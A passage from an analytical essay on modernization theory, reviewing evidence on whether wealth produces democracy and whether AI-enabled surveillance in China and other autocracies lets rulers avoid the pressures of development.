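| Polity2 score of 6 or more | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.213 | 0.497 |
| Competitive elections | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.369 | 0.692 |
| Competitive elections, at least half of men can vote | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.267 | 0.550 |
| Competitive elections, all men can vote | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.247 | 0.549 |
| Liberal democracy | 0.014 | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.227 |

An autocracy with an income of $10,000 is only 1.5 percentage points more likely to introduce competitive elections within a year than one with an income of $1,000. Over twenty years, the difference is 69 points. But few autocracies become ten times richer under one regime. For a doubling of income, the same estimate gives a difference of about 21 points over twenty years.

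We should expect some increase, since small yearly chances add up. But an advantage of 1.5 points a year can add up to at most 30 points in twenty years, less than half of what Treisman finds. One possible reason for the gap is that the one-year estimate is very uncertain. The true yearly advantage could plausibly be as high as 4.5 points, or about 60 points over twenty years. So the one-year and twenty-year figures may describe the same effect, which is too small to detect in a single year.

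The twenty-year estimate of 0.692 comes from 307 observations, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The twenty-year estimates can also make income look more important than it is, because an autocracy leaves the sample when it becomes a democracy. Its transition therefore always comes at the end of its record, when a growing country is at its richest. Adjusting for worldwide trends only partly solves this problem. Acemoglu and colleagues warned about this kind of selection in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*.

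The result also depends on the period. In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2014), Treisman repeated the test by Acemoglu and colleagues for 1960–2000 and found no effect of income, even over twenty years. He found an effect when he went back to 1820 and looked only at countries that were not yet democracies. He reasonably left out the others because a country with a perfect democracy score can't rise any further. But much of the evidence that wealth creates democracies still comes from before 1960.

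### Leaders as triggers

Treisman explains the delay with conditional modernization theory, in which wealth makes a country ready for democracy but something else has to set off the change.

Only autocracy can last at low incomes, and only democracy can last at high incomes. In between, either can last, because people's choices depend on what they expect others to do. Few citizens will join a protest if they think they will be alone, and few officials will abandon a ruler whom everyone else still obeys. A middle-income country can therefore remain an autocracy for decades even if most people would prefer a democracy. Economists call autocracy and democracy two equilibria of such a country, because under either one nobody gains by acting differently while everyone else carries on as before.

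Then something, usually a change of leader, upsets those expectations. Officials no longer know whom others will support, and the opposition may sense an opening. In a poor country, another autocrat takes over, but people in a middle-income country may settle on democracy instead, and the richer the country, the more likely this is. Argentina, long a middle-income country, alternated between autocracy and democracy from 1912, when its income was almost $7,000, until 1983.

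The effect of wealth would be hard to see from one year to the next, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every autocracy has a 10 percent chance of losing its leader in a given year, and that when this happens, a rich autocracy becomes a democracy one time in four and a poor one does so one time in 50. In any one year, 2.5 percent of the rich autocracies and 0.2 percent of the poor ones democratize. After twenty years, 40 percent of the rich ones and 4 percent of the poor ones have done so.

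In the 2014 paper, Treisman listed the 21 dictators since 1875 whose countries' income per head passed $6,000 (in 1990 dollars) while they ruled. Most of them froze or reversed political reform. Within ten years of their departure, 16 of the 21 countries had become more democratic. The average gain was 8.1 points on Polity's 21-point scale, against 1.1 for non-democracies in general. Under Francisco Franco, Spain's income per head quadrupled and its number of telephones rose from 295,000 to 7.8 million. The regime stayed harsh until Franco died in 1975, and Spain became a full democracy a few years later.

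These 21 cases are not independent, because four of the dictators ruled the Soviet Union or its allies, and all four countries opened up in the same few years. But the pattern also holds in Treisman's statistics. Over ten-year periods, the long-run effect of income was 0.17 if the leader had left in the previous period and 0.05 (indistinguishable from zero) if the leader had stayed.

Political scientists disagree about what triggers democratization. Kennedy thinks it is economic crisis, and Miller thinks it is the violent removal of a leader, which reveals that the state is weak. Treisman found that crises and lost wars matter only if the leader loses office as a result, and that peaceful handovers have a stronger effect than violent ones. He thinks a change of leader matters because the new one might be a reformer. Reformers tend either to democratize or to lose power quickly, so the autocrats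 who last are mostly hardliners. Even reformers do less after their first year.

### Why growth protects a dictator and wealth does not

In Treisman's account, growth and income have opposite political effects, even though income is the result of past growth. Fast growth makes citizens more content and gives the government more money, so the leader is less likely to fall. But the longer growth lasts, the richer and better educated the country becomes, and the harder it is for the leader to hand power to a successor who will preserve the regime.

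Dictators often look safest shortly before they fall. Income per head in Indonesia tripled under Suharto, and in 1996 his rule looked as steady as ever. An economic crisis followed, and protesters forced him out in 1998.

The theory fits the evidence better than a simple version of modernization theory, but it is harder to test because its defenders can say of any rich, stable autocracy that the trigger hasn't come yet. Singapore is a better test, because it has replaced its prime minister peacefully three times, in 1990, 2004 and 2024, and the same party still governs. Treisman calls Singapore the hardest exception to explain and says the theory still needs more precise predictions.

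### Objections to the methods, and newer tests

Some critics of Acemoglu and colleagues used an estimator called system GMM, which uses past changes in income to help estimate the effect of its level. The method suits slow-moving data like these, and it produced larger effects of development on democracy. But it is valid only if a country's growth is unrelated to its permanent tendency toward democracy, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this condition fails here. If history gave some countries both faster growth and a lasting tendency toward democracy, then using past growth in the estimate brings back the historical influence that fixed effects are supposed to remove.

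This objection doesn't apply to Treisman's twenty-year estimates, which don't use that method. Another argument in *Income and Democracy* is a bigger problem for the long datasets. Acemoglu and colleagues show that fixed effects overstate the effect of income if the period studied includes a critical juncture, because the juncture shifts income and democracy together. They name nineteenth-century industrialization as a possible juncture, and Boix and Stokes, Boix, and Treisman find much of their evidence in that period. Critics can answer that if industrialization counts as a juncture, the two theories are hard to tell apart, since Lipset also thought industrialization made countries democratic.

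Since 2021, statisticians have used this question to try out new methods, and their results still disagree:

- *Incorporating Prior Knowledge of Latent Group Structure in Panel Data Models* (2022) sorts countries into groups and finds that the effect of income varies widely between them.
- *Panel data models with randomly generated groups* (2025) finds no support for more than one group. Its long-run effect of income is positive and about as large as the one Acemoglu and colleagues found before they added fixed effects, though the paper describes it as very small.
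- *Robust Inference Methods for Latent Group Panel Models under Possible Group Non-Separation* (2025) uses data on 90 countries and finds that groups differ mainly in how persistent their level of democracy is, and not clearly in the effect of income.
- *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (2026) uses a more flexible model to recheck published estimates that found no effect of income or literacy on democracy. Both turn out to be stronger than published. But the test is whether a variable improves forecasts, and something can do that without being a cause.

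On balance, the evidence that wealth preserves democracies is stronger than the evidence that it creates them. Wealth probably does help create democracies, but the effect takes decades and its size depends on the period.

### What surveillance could break

If Przeworski and Limongi are right, there is no special link between wealth and the fall of dictatorships for surveillance to break. Surveillance could still lower the chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy at every income level. But if rich democracies never fell, this would only delay democracy, since even a 0.5 percent yearly chance of transition would eventually make every rich country democratic. To prevent that, surveillance would have to reduce the chance to zero or make rich democracies fail.

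If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, rich autocracies can survive without any new technology, so a rich China that stayed autocratic would not show that AI had changed anything. Surveillance would matter if it altered institutions. Its spread might be a critical juncture, after which countries with weak limits on their rulers would diverge from the rest.

Surveillance could do the most to break the link between wealth and democracy if conditional modernization theory is right. It could prevent triggers by warning a ruler about plots or unrest. It could also stop people from coordinating after a trigger, so that a new autocrat replaces the old one even in a rich country. In the invented example above, halving either the chance of losing a leader or the chance that a change of leader leads to democracy would cut the share of rich autocracies that democratize within twenty years from 40 to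 22 percent. Halving both would cut it to 12 percent.

Treisman expects continued modernization to wear down even autocracies that rule mainly by manipulating information, but he lists the effect of new surveillance technology as an open question. That question will take years to answer because the theory describes change over long periods. For an autocracy that installed AI-enabled surveillance in 2017, the first twenty-year observation will not be complete until 2037.

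## How autocracies grew richer and stayed in power before AI

By the early 2000s, several political scientists thought autocrats had learned to keep their economies growing without giving up control, and their main example was China. None of the methods they described needed AI. If they were right, AI-enabled surveillance adds to tools that already worked, and its own effect will be hard to isolate.

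### The Chinese Communist Party after 1989

After the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, many observers expected the Communist Party to lose power. Nathan (2003), in *Authoritarian Resilience*, admitted that he had been one of them. Instead, the party brought inflation under control, restarted growth and crushed its organized opponents. Nathan, a China specialist at Columbia University, credited four changes in how it governed:

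- Leaders handed over power on schedule and by agreed rules.
- Officials rose mainly through ability, and less through loyalty to a patron.
- Separate bodies ran propaganda, the economy and the army, with less interference from the top leader.
- Ordinary people gained ways to complain, such as suing a government agency or taking a grievance to a petitions office.

Orderly succession matters a great deal if conditional modernization theory is right, because a change of leader is then the usual trigger for democratization. In China these changes had been dangerous. Mao Zedong had one presumed successor thrown into prison, where he died, and another died in a plane crash after allegedly plotting a coup. Deng Xiaoping removed two successors he had chosen himself. But Hu Jintao waited for ten years as the presumed heir, and took over the party from Jiang Zemin in 2002 without a purge. The constitution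 limited the state president to two terms, and in 1997 the party's top leaders had informally agreed not to reappoint anyone who had reached 70. (Jiang, who was 71 at the time, got a one-time exemption.)

The complaint channels helped the party absorb discontent. Chinese citizens brought 98,600 suits against government agencies in 1999, and won or favorably settled between 27 and 40 percent of such cases. These channels favor complaints from individuals over those from groups, and they direct anger at local officials rather than at leaders in Beijing.

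Nathan also cites a 1993 survey in which 94 percent of respondents agreed that people should trust and obey the government, though some may have hidden their real views, which would inflate that figure. *China's Changing of the Guard* (2003), from the same journal issue, is more skeptical than Nathan and argues that the party's institutions fell far short of what a rapidly modernizing country needs.

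### Xi Jinping and the succession rules

Nathan thought the succession rules would last because no faction was strong enough to break them. He expected Jiang to give up command of the military in early 2003, but Jiang kept it until 2004. Then, in March 2018, Xi Jinping, who had led the party since 2012, got China's legislature to remove the two-term limit on the presidency. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022 and has no obvious successor. He was 69 then, so he did not technically break the age rule, but he will be 74 when the next party congress meets in 2027.

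The succession rules depended on a balance between factions, and they broke down once Xi became strong enough to upset it. That is a serious problem for Nathan's explanation, since the party has stayed in power without them. Perhaps orderly succession was never as important as Nathan thought, or perhaps the party will suffer the consequences only when it has to replace Xi. Dropping the term limit postpones the next change of leader but leaves the party without an agreed way to manage one.

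The complaint channels have lasted better, though in a different form. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe much tighter control of the media, civil society and online speech than under Jiang and Hu. The outlets Nathan had praised included a commercial press that exposed local wrongdoing. In 2018 regulators told Q Daily, known as the last liberal news site in China, to shut down for a month and reflect on its errors, and by late 2020 it appeared to be inactive.

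Chinese officials also took complaints online. According to Repnikova's *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism*, there are about 137,000 government accounts on the social network Weibo, where people ask about anything from public toilets to housing demolitions. Every week the party's main newspaper ranks these accounts by how well they solve problems.

### Denying opponents the means to organize

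Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005), in *Development and Democracy*, offered an explanation that applies to autocracies in general. They agreed that growth helps a ruler's opponents, because it brings better communications and more educated people to recruit. But opponents also have to spread information, choose leaders and agree on a plan. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs used the term "coordination goods" for public goods that are critical to this work but matter much less to the economy. There are four:

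- Political rights, such as free speech and the right to demonstrate.
- Broader human rights, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest and the right to travel.
- A free press.
- Wide access to higher education.

Roads, health care and primary schools help the economy more than coordination goods do, and they are less useful to the opposition. An autocrat can therefore provide them while restricting coordination goods. Many earlier dictators suppressed both and ruined their economies.

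Bueno de Mesquita and Downs tested the idea on about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. Allowing a free press and civil liberties cut an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 percent. For a government with a 95 percent chance of surviving each year, that would shorten its expected time in power from 20 years to four or five. Other public goods either had no effect on survival or improved it. Where rulers suppressed coordination goods like a free press more heavily, democracy took longer to follow growth.

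Some of that effect may run the other way, because a government that is losing control may be unable to silence the press. The study also found that growth combined with suppression makes democratization less likely for at least five to ten years, which is consistent with Treisman's finding that wealth takes ten or twenty years to have much effect. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs allow that autocrats could sustain significant growth while suppressing coordination goods, except at the highest levels of income.

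The theory is weakest on education. China has greatly expanded its universities since the late 1990s, and the Communist Party has kept control. Murtin and Wacziarg found that primary schooling was the level of education that predicted democracy a decade later, yet Bueno de Mesquita and Downs consider it a safe public good for a dictator to provide.

### Censoring crowds and tolerating critics

Chinese censorship shows how a government can separate harmless complaints from dangerous ones. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them, and later checked which had disappeared. They gathered about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analyzed a random sample of 127,283. Censors had removed roughly 13 percent, largely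 by hand.

The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each one. Some events involved protests or crowds, or people who had organized them before. In three of these cases, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, censors removed about 80 percent of the posts that took a side, whether they supported or attacked the government. For three sensitive subjects with no potential for protest, including the one-child policy, censors removed about 10 percent of such posts, again regardless of side. A random sample of posts from all the bursts showed the same pattern.

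After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumor that iodized salt protects against radiation set off panic buying in one Chinese province. Censors heavily suppressed posts about the rumor, although it had nothing to do with the government. Yet they left up a post that accused a named city government of greed and said its officials all had mistresses. King and colleagues concluded that the Chinese people were "individually free but collectively in chains". Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions, and censors removed both at a high rate all the time.

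Tolerating criticism can help a ruler learn which policies and local officials people dislike. But the study couldn't measure self-censorship or the effect of arresting bloggers. The researchers thought the conversations they couldn't see were probably the ones the government cared about most.

The data also come from before Xi took power, and censors may be less tolerant now. Deng and colleagues describe a 2016 incident in which an editor at the internet company Tencent made a typing error that implied Xi had "flipped out" during a speech. The authorities used the error as a reason to close comment sections on several major websites, even though it had nothing to do with organizing a protest. Since 2017, founders of online chat groups have also been responsible for what members write.

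### Less terror, more spin

Rulers in many autocracies have also become less violent. Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that dictators used to rule mainly through fear, but many now survive by convincing the public that they are competent. They expanded the argument in their 2022 book, *Spin Dictators*. Their examples include Vladimir Putin's Russia and Hugo Chávez's Venezuela.

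One dataset covers every leader who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Of the dictators who took over in the 1980s, 62 percent presided over more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who took over in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent among those who took over in the 1970s to 16 percent among those who took over in the 2000s. Human rights groups now uncover more abuses than they used to, so the real decline may be larger.

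Violence can ruin a ruler's reputation for competence. Between 1989 and 2011, governments killed more than 25 people in each of 46 crackdowns on unarmed protests. In 30 percent of these crackdowns more people joined the opposition, and in 17 percent members of the security forces defected. Both outcomes were more common in richer countries. So rulers hide their repression by charging opponents with ordinary crimes, such as corruption, disrupting traffic and illegal elk hunting.

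Guriev and Treisman attribute much of the change to rising education, though they also mention the end of the Cold War and the human rights movement. If they are right, prosperity put pressure on autocrats, who responded by changing how they ruled. Some of the changes look like liberalization, but rulers still harassed opposition candidates and biased the media. In 1975 almost half of non-democracies had no elected legislature. By 2015 more than two-thirds had one in which parties other than the ruler's held at least a few seats.

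The shift is also reversible. Turkey detained tens of thousands of people after a failed coup in 2016, and Russia has jailed critics of its war in Ukraine since 2022. China never fit the model well, and its mass detention of Uyghurs in the Xinjiang region fits even less.

Manipulation should also become harder as a country develops, because educated people are better at seeing through it. Gallup surveys support this, since highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government in democracies but tend to be more critical of it in autocracies. Guriev and Treisman therefore expect manipulation to work best at middle incomes, so rich autocracies need another explanation.

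### Oil

Apart from Singapore, the only autocracies that Treisman found above about $25,000 a head were oil states. He thinks they grew rich without modernizing.

His explanation draws on the political scientist Michael Ross. A ruler with oil money doesn't have to bargain with citizens over taxes, and can keep them content with cheap gasoline and government jobs. Oil exports also push up the exchange rate, which makes a country's other exports too expensive to compete. Without textile factories and similar industries, fewer women take paid jobs, and a large industrial workforce never forms. People in the major oil states have also had less schooling than is usual at their level of income. Oil therefore removes several of the pressures that growth normally puts on an autocrat, and income from AI might do the same if a state could earn it without employing many people.

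Oil also gives rulers more to lose, because a new government could easily seize the wells.

Oil wealth hasn't always kept countries autocratic. Oil producers were about as democratic as other countries until the 1970s, when prices soared and governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. In Latin America oil has not prevented democracy, and scholars disagree about why.

Excluding the big oil and gas producers, richer countries have tended to be more democratic in every year since 1973. The correlation between income and Polity scores of democracy ranged from 0.40 to 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was lowest in 2014, but one year is not enough to show that the link is weakening.

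### Singapore

Singapore has no oil and became rich through trade, manufacturing and finance, with an educated workforce. It should therefore have faced nearly all the pressures to liberalize that come with development. Yet the same party has governed since 1959, and it won 87 of 97 seats in the 2025 election.

Singapore's first prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, held more than 100 political prisoners early in his rule and later turned to quieter methods. Guriev and Treisman quote his account of how he got students to leave schools they had occupied. He sealed off the area, cut the water and electricity, and told the parents that dysentery was about to spread. Lee recalled telling this story to China's premier after the Tiananmen killings. He also criticized Malaysia's prime minister for arresting a rival under a security law in 1998 instead of using an ordinary criminal charge.

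Lee left newspapers in private hands but managed them discreetly. He also often talked about the economy. When Guriev and Treisman counted the words in speeches by 18 leaders, including democrats such as Barack Obama, they found that Lee used the most economic vocabulary.

His government also provided housing and reliable commercial courts. Most Singaporeans live in apartments that the state built, and the courts gave property owners the protection they wanted without a change of government.

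Treisman calls Singapore the only state without huge oil revenues that has long avoided the political dangers of development without harming its growth. Other autocrats may find it hard to copy because it is a single city whose leaders can see most of what their officials do. In China, Deng and colleagues report, local officials sometimes hide protests from their superiors and invent minor problems so they can claim to have solved them.

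### China and the forecast for 2015

In 1996 Henry Rowen, a public policy professor at Stanford, predicted that China would become a democracy around 2015. He had noticed that every country with an income above $8,000 per person, apart from oil exporters, had at least a "Partly Free" rating from Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights and civil liberties. China was on course to reach that income by 2015.

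Rowen restated the forecast in *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (2001), but predicted only that China would be at least Partly Free, a much weaker standard than democracy and one that Singapore met. He also moved the date to 2020 after correcting his income projection. In *When will the Chinese people be free?* (2007), he returned the date to 2015 and added that China would be fully Free by 2025.

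Rowen was right about the economy. *The Twilight of Communist Party Rule in China* (The American Interest, 2015) puts China's income per head at $13,216 at purchasing-power parity a quarter-century after Tiananmen. Rowen's figure of $8,000 was in 1995 dollars, or about $12,400 in 2014 prices, so China had just about reached it. But Freedom House still rates China Not Free.

*The Longest March* (2018) reran Rowen's model and found that it doesn't predict democracy in China before 2030–35. So Rowen's failed forecast doesn't refute modernization theory, but it shows how easily the theory's supporters can postpone the predicted date.

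China's income per head in 2025 was $29,191 at purchasing-power parity, or very roughly $20,000 in the 2011 dollars Treisman uses. In 2016, when it was under $15,000, Treisman thought China was no more unusual than Uzbekistan or Iran, which is harder to argue now. By the same rough conversion, Spain was at about $15,500 near the end of its dictatorship and East Germany reached about $22,000, so China is still within the range where autocracies without oil have survived, but near the top. If its income per head grows by 4 percent a year, it will pass Treisman's $25,000 threshold in about 2030 and join Singapore as a real exception.

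### Earlier exceptions

Treisman replies that countries seen as exceptions have often just democratized late. Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and authoritarian Argentina all once seemed too rich to be autocracies, and all three later became democracies. Indonesia held free elections in 1999, a year after Suharto fell. The Soviet Union urbanized and educated its population under Leonid Brezhnev but democratized only after Mikhail Gorbachev took over.

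This is a good reason not to treat China's current political system as permanent, but the list includes some special cases. Germany, Italy and Argentina became democracies after losing wars, and foreign armies occupied the first two. China has nuclear weapons, so no foreign army is likely to occupy it. Russia, the largest of the Soviet successor states, has become an autocracy again.

Treisman also found that about two-thirds of past democratizations happened partly because rulers made mistakes, such as starting a war they lost. China's leaders have studied the Soviet collapse to avoid repeating Gorbachev's mistakes. The earlier exceptions are a good guide to China's future only if autocrats keep making mistakes as often as they used to.

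## The case that AI-enabled surveillance breaks the link

Before digital surveillance, most autocrats had to guess which citizens would organize against them. Lee Kuan Yew could monitor a single city, but the rulers of large countries depended on informers and on local officials who often hid bad news. Several political scientists argue that digital surveillance has eased this problem and that AI will ease it further. A country could then become rich, educated and urban without its rulers facing the pressures that used to come with development.

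Many observers once expected digital technology to weaken autocrats. Diamond's *Liberation Technology* (2010) argued that the internet and mobile phones would help citizens mobilize against them, though it noted that autocrats were learning to use these tools too. Ten years later, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* concluded that digital tools had made dictatorships more durable. Feldstein's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (2019) called these technologies a "game-changer" for autocrats and singled out AI because it connects and improves the tools that police already have.

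### The Golden Shield

China's police ministry proposed a digital surveillance system called the Golden Shield in 1998, and the central government began funding it in 2001. The political scientist Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, describes its parts, which police added roughly in this order:

1. A population database holds each resident's photo, ID number, address and household members, and connects to databases across the country.
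2. A second database lists residents whom the police consider a threat to social order or the regime.
3. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés, stations, airports and ticket offices scan people's ID cards, so the police know where they are.
4. Software searches websites and social media for keywords and reports signs of unrest. Police can trace a post to an internet address and use the population database to identify its author.
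5. Street cameras joined the system in the late 2000s.
6. Facial recognition later made it possible to identify people who had not shown an ID card.

A Chinese official told Xu in 2015 how the police use the system against petitioners, people who take complaints about local officials to a higher authority. When a petitioner on the watchlist books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the police back home, who send officers to stop the trip. Nathan had credited petitions offices with absorbing discontent, but the police were using surveillance to keep petitioners from reaching them.

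*The party's AI* (2025), by Ryan, Allen and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives two later examples. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that software in Hangzhou had matched a man on the street to a fugitive and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. After the 2022 "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns, police visited protesters at home and warned them never to protest again. Some had covered their faces and had no contact with officers at the protests. By then many police forces had phone trackers as well as cameras.

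Police also wanted to act before anything happened. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck 2017) reports that in 2017 China's security chief briefed the country's top leaders on using AI to predict threats to social order. The harshest version of this approach was in Xinjiang, where Kendall-Taylor and colleagues describe neighborhoods surrounded by gates with facial recognition. The software determined who could pass and whom the police would detain on the spot.

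### What language models added

The police soon had more footage and records than officers could review. Ryan and colleagues argue that combining data from different departments, and acting on it in time, is at least as hard as collecting it. Language models can help by reading and summarizing large amounts of free text, such as police reports.

In Shanghai's Pudong district, a "City Brain" launched in 2018 tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to park visitors, and had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. In 2023 one of the district's towns ordered software to analyze 2,300 video feeds. The software was meant to spot illegally parked cars and "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms", which the town could pass up to the district. The town did not specify in the order what kind of gathering should set off an alarm.

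In February 2025 Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to its City Brain. Many police bureaus announced similar plans that year, often to assess risks and dispatch officers. One county force in Gansu province said its system could analyze suspects' movements and vehicles. Police are also exploring the use of DeepSeek to write reports, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

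Local governments were still buying systems in 2026 to track people, analyze their behavior and predict unrest, according to *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times analysis of more than a dozen procurement documents. They are also adding vision and language models to millions of old cameras, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which traces the push to a 2024 directive that followed violent attacks. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for software that flags incidents as they begin to develop and, when it misses one, reviews the recordings to improve.

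AI has also taken over much of the censorship that people did largely by hand when King and colleagues studied it in 2011. But Ryan and colleagues found, from more than 100 job postings for censors, that companies still need people for cultural and political judgment. The Chinese government is also developing models that can monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial models handle these languages poorly.

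Much of this evidence shows what officials wanted to buy or what companies wanted to sell. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Beijing police fair in June 2026 where vendors advertised cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". Ryan and colleagues warn that vendors and local officials both have reasons to exaggerate, and judged in late 2025 that the use of generative AI in these systems was still at an early stage. Most of the 100-plus ideas in CSET's *Xiamen Government AI Use Cases*, a list from one Chinese city, are for routine tasks such as catching errors in paperwork, although several involve surveillance.

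In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) see AI as a way for China's leaders to get around a divided bureaucracy. Xi has centralized authority over internal security without unifying the agencies that carry it out, and the new AI platforms are supposed to let leaders see what is happening across those agencies. Rinaldi and Mei expect this to create new vulnerabilities too. They also find that decades of economic and social change have made China harder to control, as modernization theory would predict.

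### Services or arrests

Xu's theory explains why better information would change how an autocrat governs. He divides a ruler's opponents into radicals, who are likely to organize protests, and moderates, who are more numerous and might join in. A successful protest usually needs both. Because of preference falsification, the ruler can't easily tell radicals from moderates, or either group from loyal citizens.

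Arresting people at random can provoke a backlash, damage the economy and split the elite. Paying radicals to stay quiet is expensive, and they may take the money and protest anyway. So a ruler who cannot identify the radicals provides public services for everyone, which keeps enough moderates from protesting even though it does not win over the radicals. Once surveillance can identify the radicals, the ruler can arrest or intimidate them and spend less on services.

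Suppose a district has 200 radicals, and that services good enough to keep the moderates quiet cost 10 million yuan a year. Watching or detaining one person costs 5,000 yuan. If the police know only that the radicals are somewhere among 10,000 students and laid-off workers, watching or detaining them all would cost 50 million yuan, so services are cheaper. If surveillance narrows the list to 1,000 people, repression costs 5 million yuan and becomes the cheaper choice. The two cost the same at 2,000 suspects, when one in ten is a radical, so the ruler can save money through repression even if most of the people on the list are innocent.

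The example leaves out the cost of the surveillance system, most of which China's central government paid on behalf of the counties. Xu limits the theory to stable autocracies without large oil revenues.

### Evidence from Chinese counties

Xu tested the theory on about 2,860 Chinese counties and city districts. County governments make a good test because they pay for both welfare and local police, and their leaders' careers depend on keeping order.

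The first test covers spending from 1994 to 2007. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups to cancel out nationwide trends. By this estimate, counties with the finished system then spent 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. The estimated increase is 3.6 percent in a model that controls for each county's spending the year before, and 6.9 percent in one that reweights the comparison counties so that their earlier trends match.

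Welfare spending still grew in the counties with the system, but more slowly. For every extra yuan these counties spent on security, they spent about 1.1 yuan less on welfare and 0.3 yuan less on agriculture than the comparison suggests they would have. Education spending did not change significantly. The main weakness is that Xu identifies the early finishers from a ministry award for excellent work on the project, so their police may already have been unusually ambitious. The data also end just two years after the first phase ended.

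The second test uses the 3111 Initiative, which installed camera systems in about 660 pilot counties in three waves, finished in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu counted 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a database kept by a US congressional commission. The cameras added about 0.1 political prisoners per county per year, which is large relative to the average of 0.13 but comes to only about 65 more prisoners a year across all the pilot counties. The true number is probably higher because the database can include only cases that outsiders know about.

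By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the others had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but he can't tell which from his data. The gap may also have closed because the other counties had their own cameras by then.

Results for public services after the cameras arrived are mixed. Pilot counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than expected, but no significant difference in welfare centers or school enrollment. They also produced less grain and cotton, which Xu treats as a sign of less support for farmers. Faster urban growth in those counties could also explain the lower output.

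The spending results support Xu's theory better than the results on public services do. But both tests mostly measure databases and ordinary cameras, because facial recognition spread in China only from the mid-2010s. They also can't show whether surveillance keeps a regime in power, since a Chinese county cannot become a democracy on its own.

The theory may apply to other kinds of autocracy. Xu cites research on Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004. The government gave officials the list in a simple software program. The listed voters' earnings then fell by 5 percent, and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

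### Do digital autocracies last longer?

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and nearly 25 years after that. Of the 91 dictatorships they followed between 2000 and 2017, 37 collapsed, and those that survived had used more digital repression on average. Governments that increased digital repression also tended to torture and kill more opponents, which suggests that surveillance supports older kinds of repression rather than replacing them.

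These figures are weak evidence that the technology was responsible. Digital tools were rare in most dictatorships in 2000, so they can't explain much of the increase in durability that began around then. Coups had also become less common, ending about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000 but only 9 percent of those that fell from 2001 to 2017. A government that is already firmly in control may also find it easier to buy and use surveillance.

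### When both sides have better technology

Phones and social media also help the opposition, so the effects might cancel out. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a mathematical model to find out. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventing an opposition group from organizing, and the group chooses how much effort to put into mobilizing people. The government falls only if prevention fails and the mobilization then succeeds:

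chance of falling = (1 − chance that prevention works) × chance that mobilization succeeds.

Technology makes it easier for the opposition to organize and for the government to prevent it. In the model, prevention always increases as technology improves, because it is easier and because the group would be more dangerous once organized. The opposition's effort may go up or down, because organizing is easier but more likely to be wasted.

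Whether technology makes the government safer depends on how much it improves prevention and how much it helps opponents who do organize. Suppose the government prevents its opponents from organizing half the time, and they overthrow it 20 percent of the time when they do organize. The government then has a 10 percent chance of falling. If technology raises these figures to 80 and 30 percent, the chance falls to 6 percent. If it raises them to 60 and 40 percent, the chance rises to 16 percent.

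Dragu and Lupu therefore don't show that technology must favor autocrats. Their model does show that studies of protests already under way can underestimate the government's advantage, because they leave out protests that never happened. It also suggests that rulers who can choose which technologies to allow will last longer. For example, a government can block a messaging app that mainly helps protesters and buy facial recognition, which protesters have little use for.

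The decline in political killings that Guriev and Treisman documented could partly have the same cause, because a government that stops protests early has fewer occasions to fire on crowds.

The model treats the government as a single actor that decides how much to repress. Prevention would be less effective than the model implies if the bureaucracy were divided, as in Rinaldi and Mei, or if a county official concealed a protest from Beijing.

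### Monitoring without informers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 employees in a country of about 16 million. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues note that, by some estimates, there was one spy for every 66 citizens. China would need about 21 million spies to match that ratio. Software makes monitoring much cheaper and may also make people resent it less.

In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu tested the second idea on 539 students at two Chinese universities in 2019. He asked them to imagine that their university had moved students into a worse dormitory without a refund, and that the students were considering a complaint to the education ministry. Some then read that the university was using student informers, some that it was monitoring students digitally, and some that it would not know who took part. The main results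 come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading this.

| Effect of the surveillance | Informers | Digital monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in other students | Down 23% | Down 10% |
| Approval of the university | Down 26% | No significant change |
| Share of students expected to join the protest | Down 18 points | Down 16 points |

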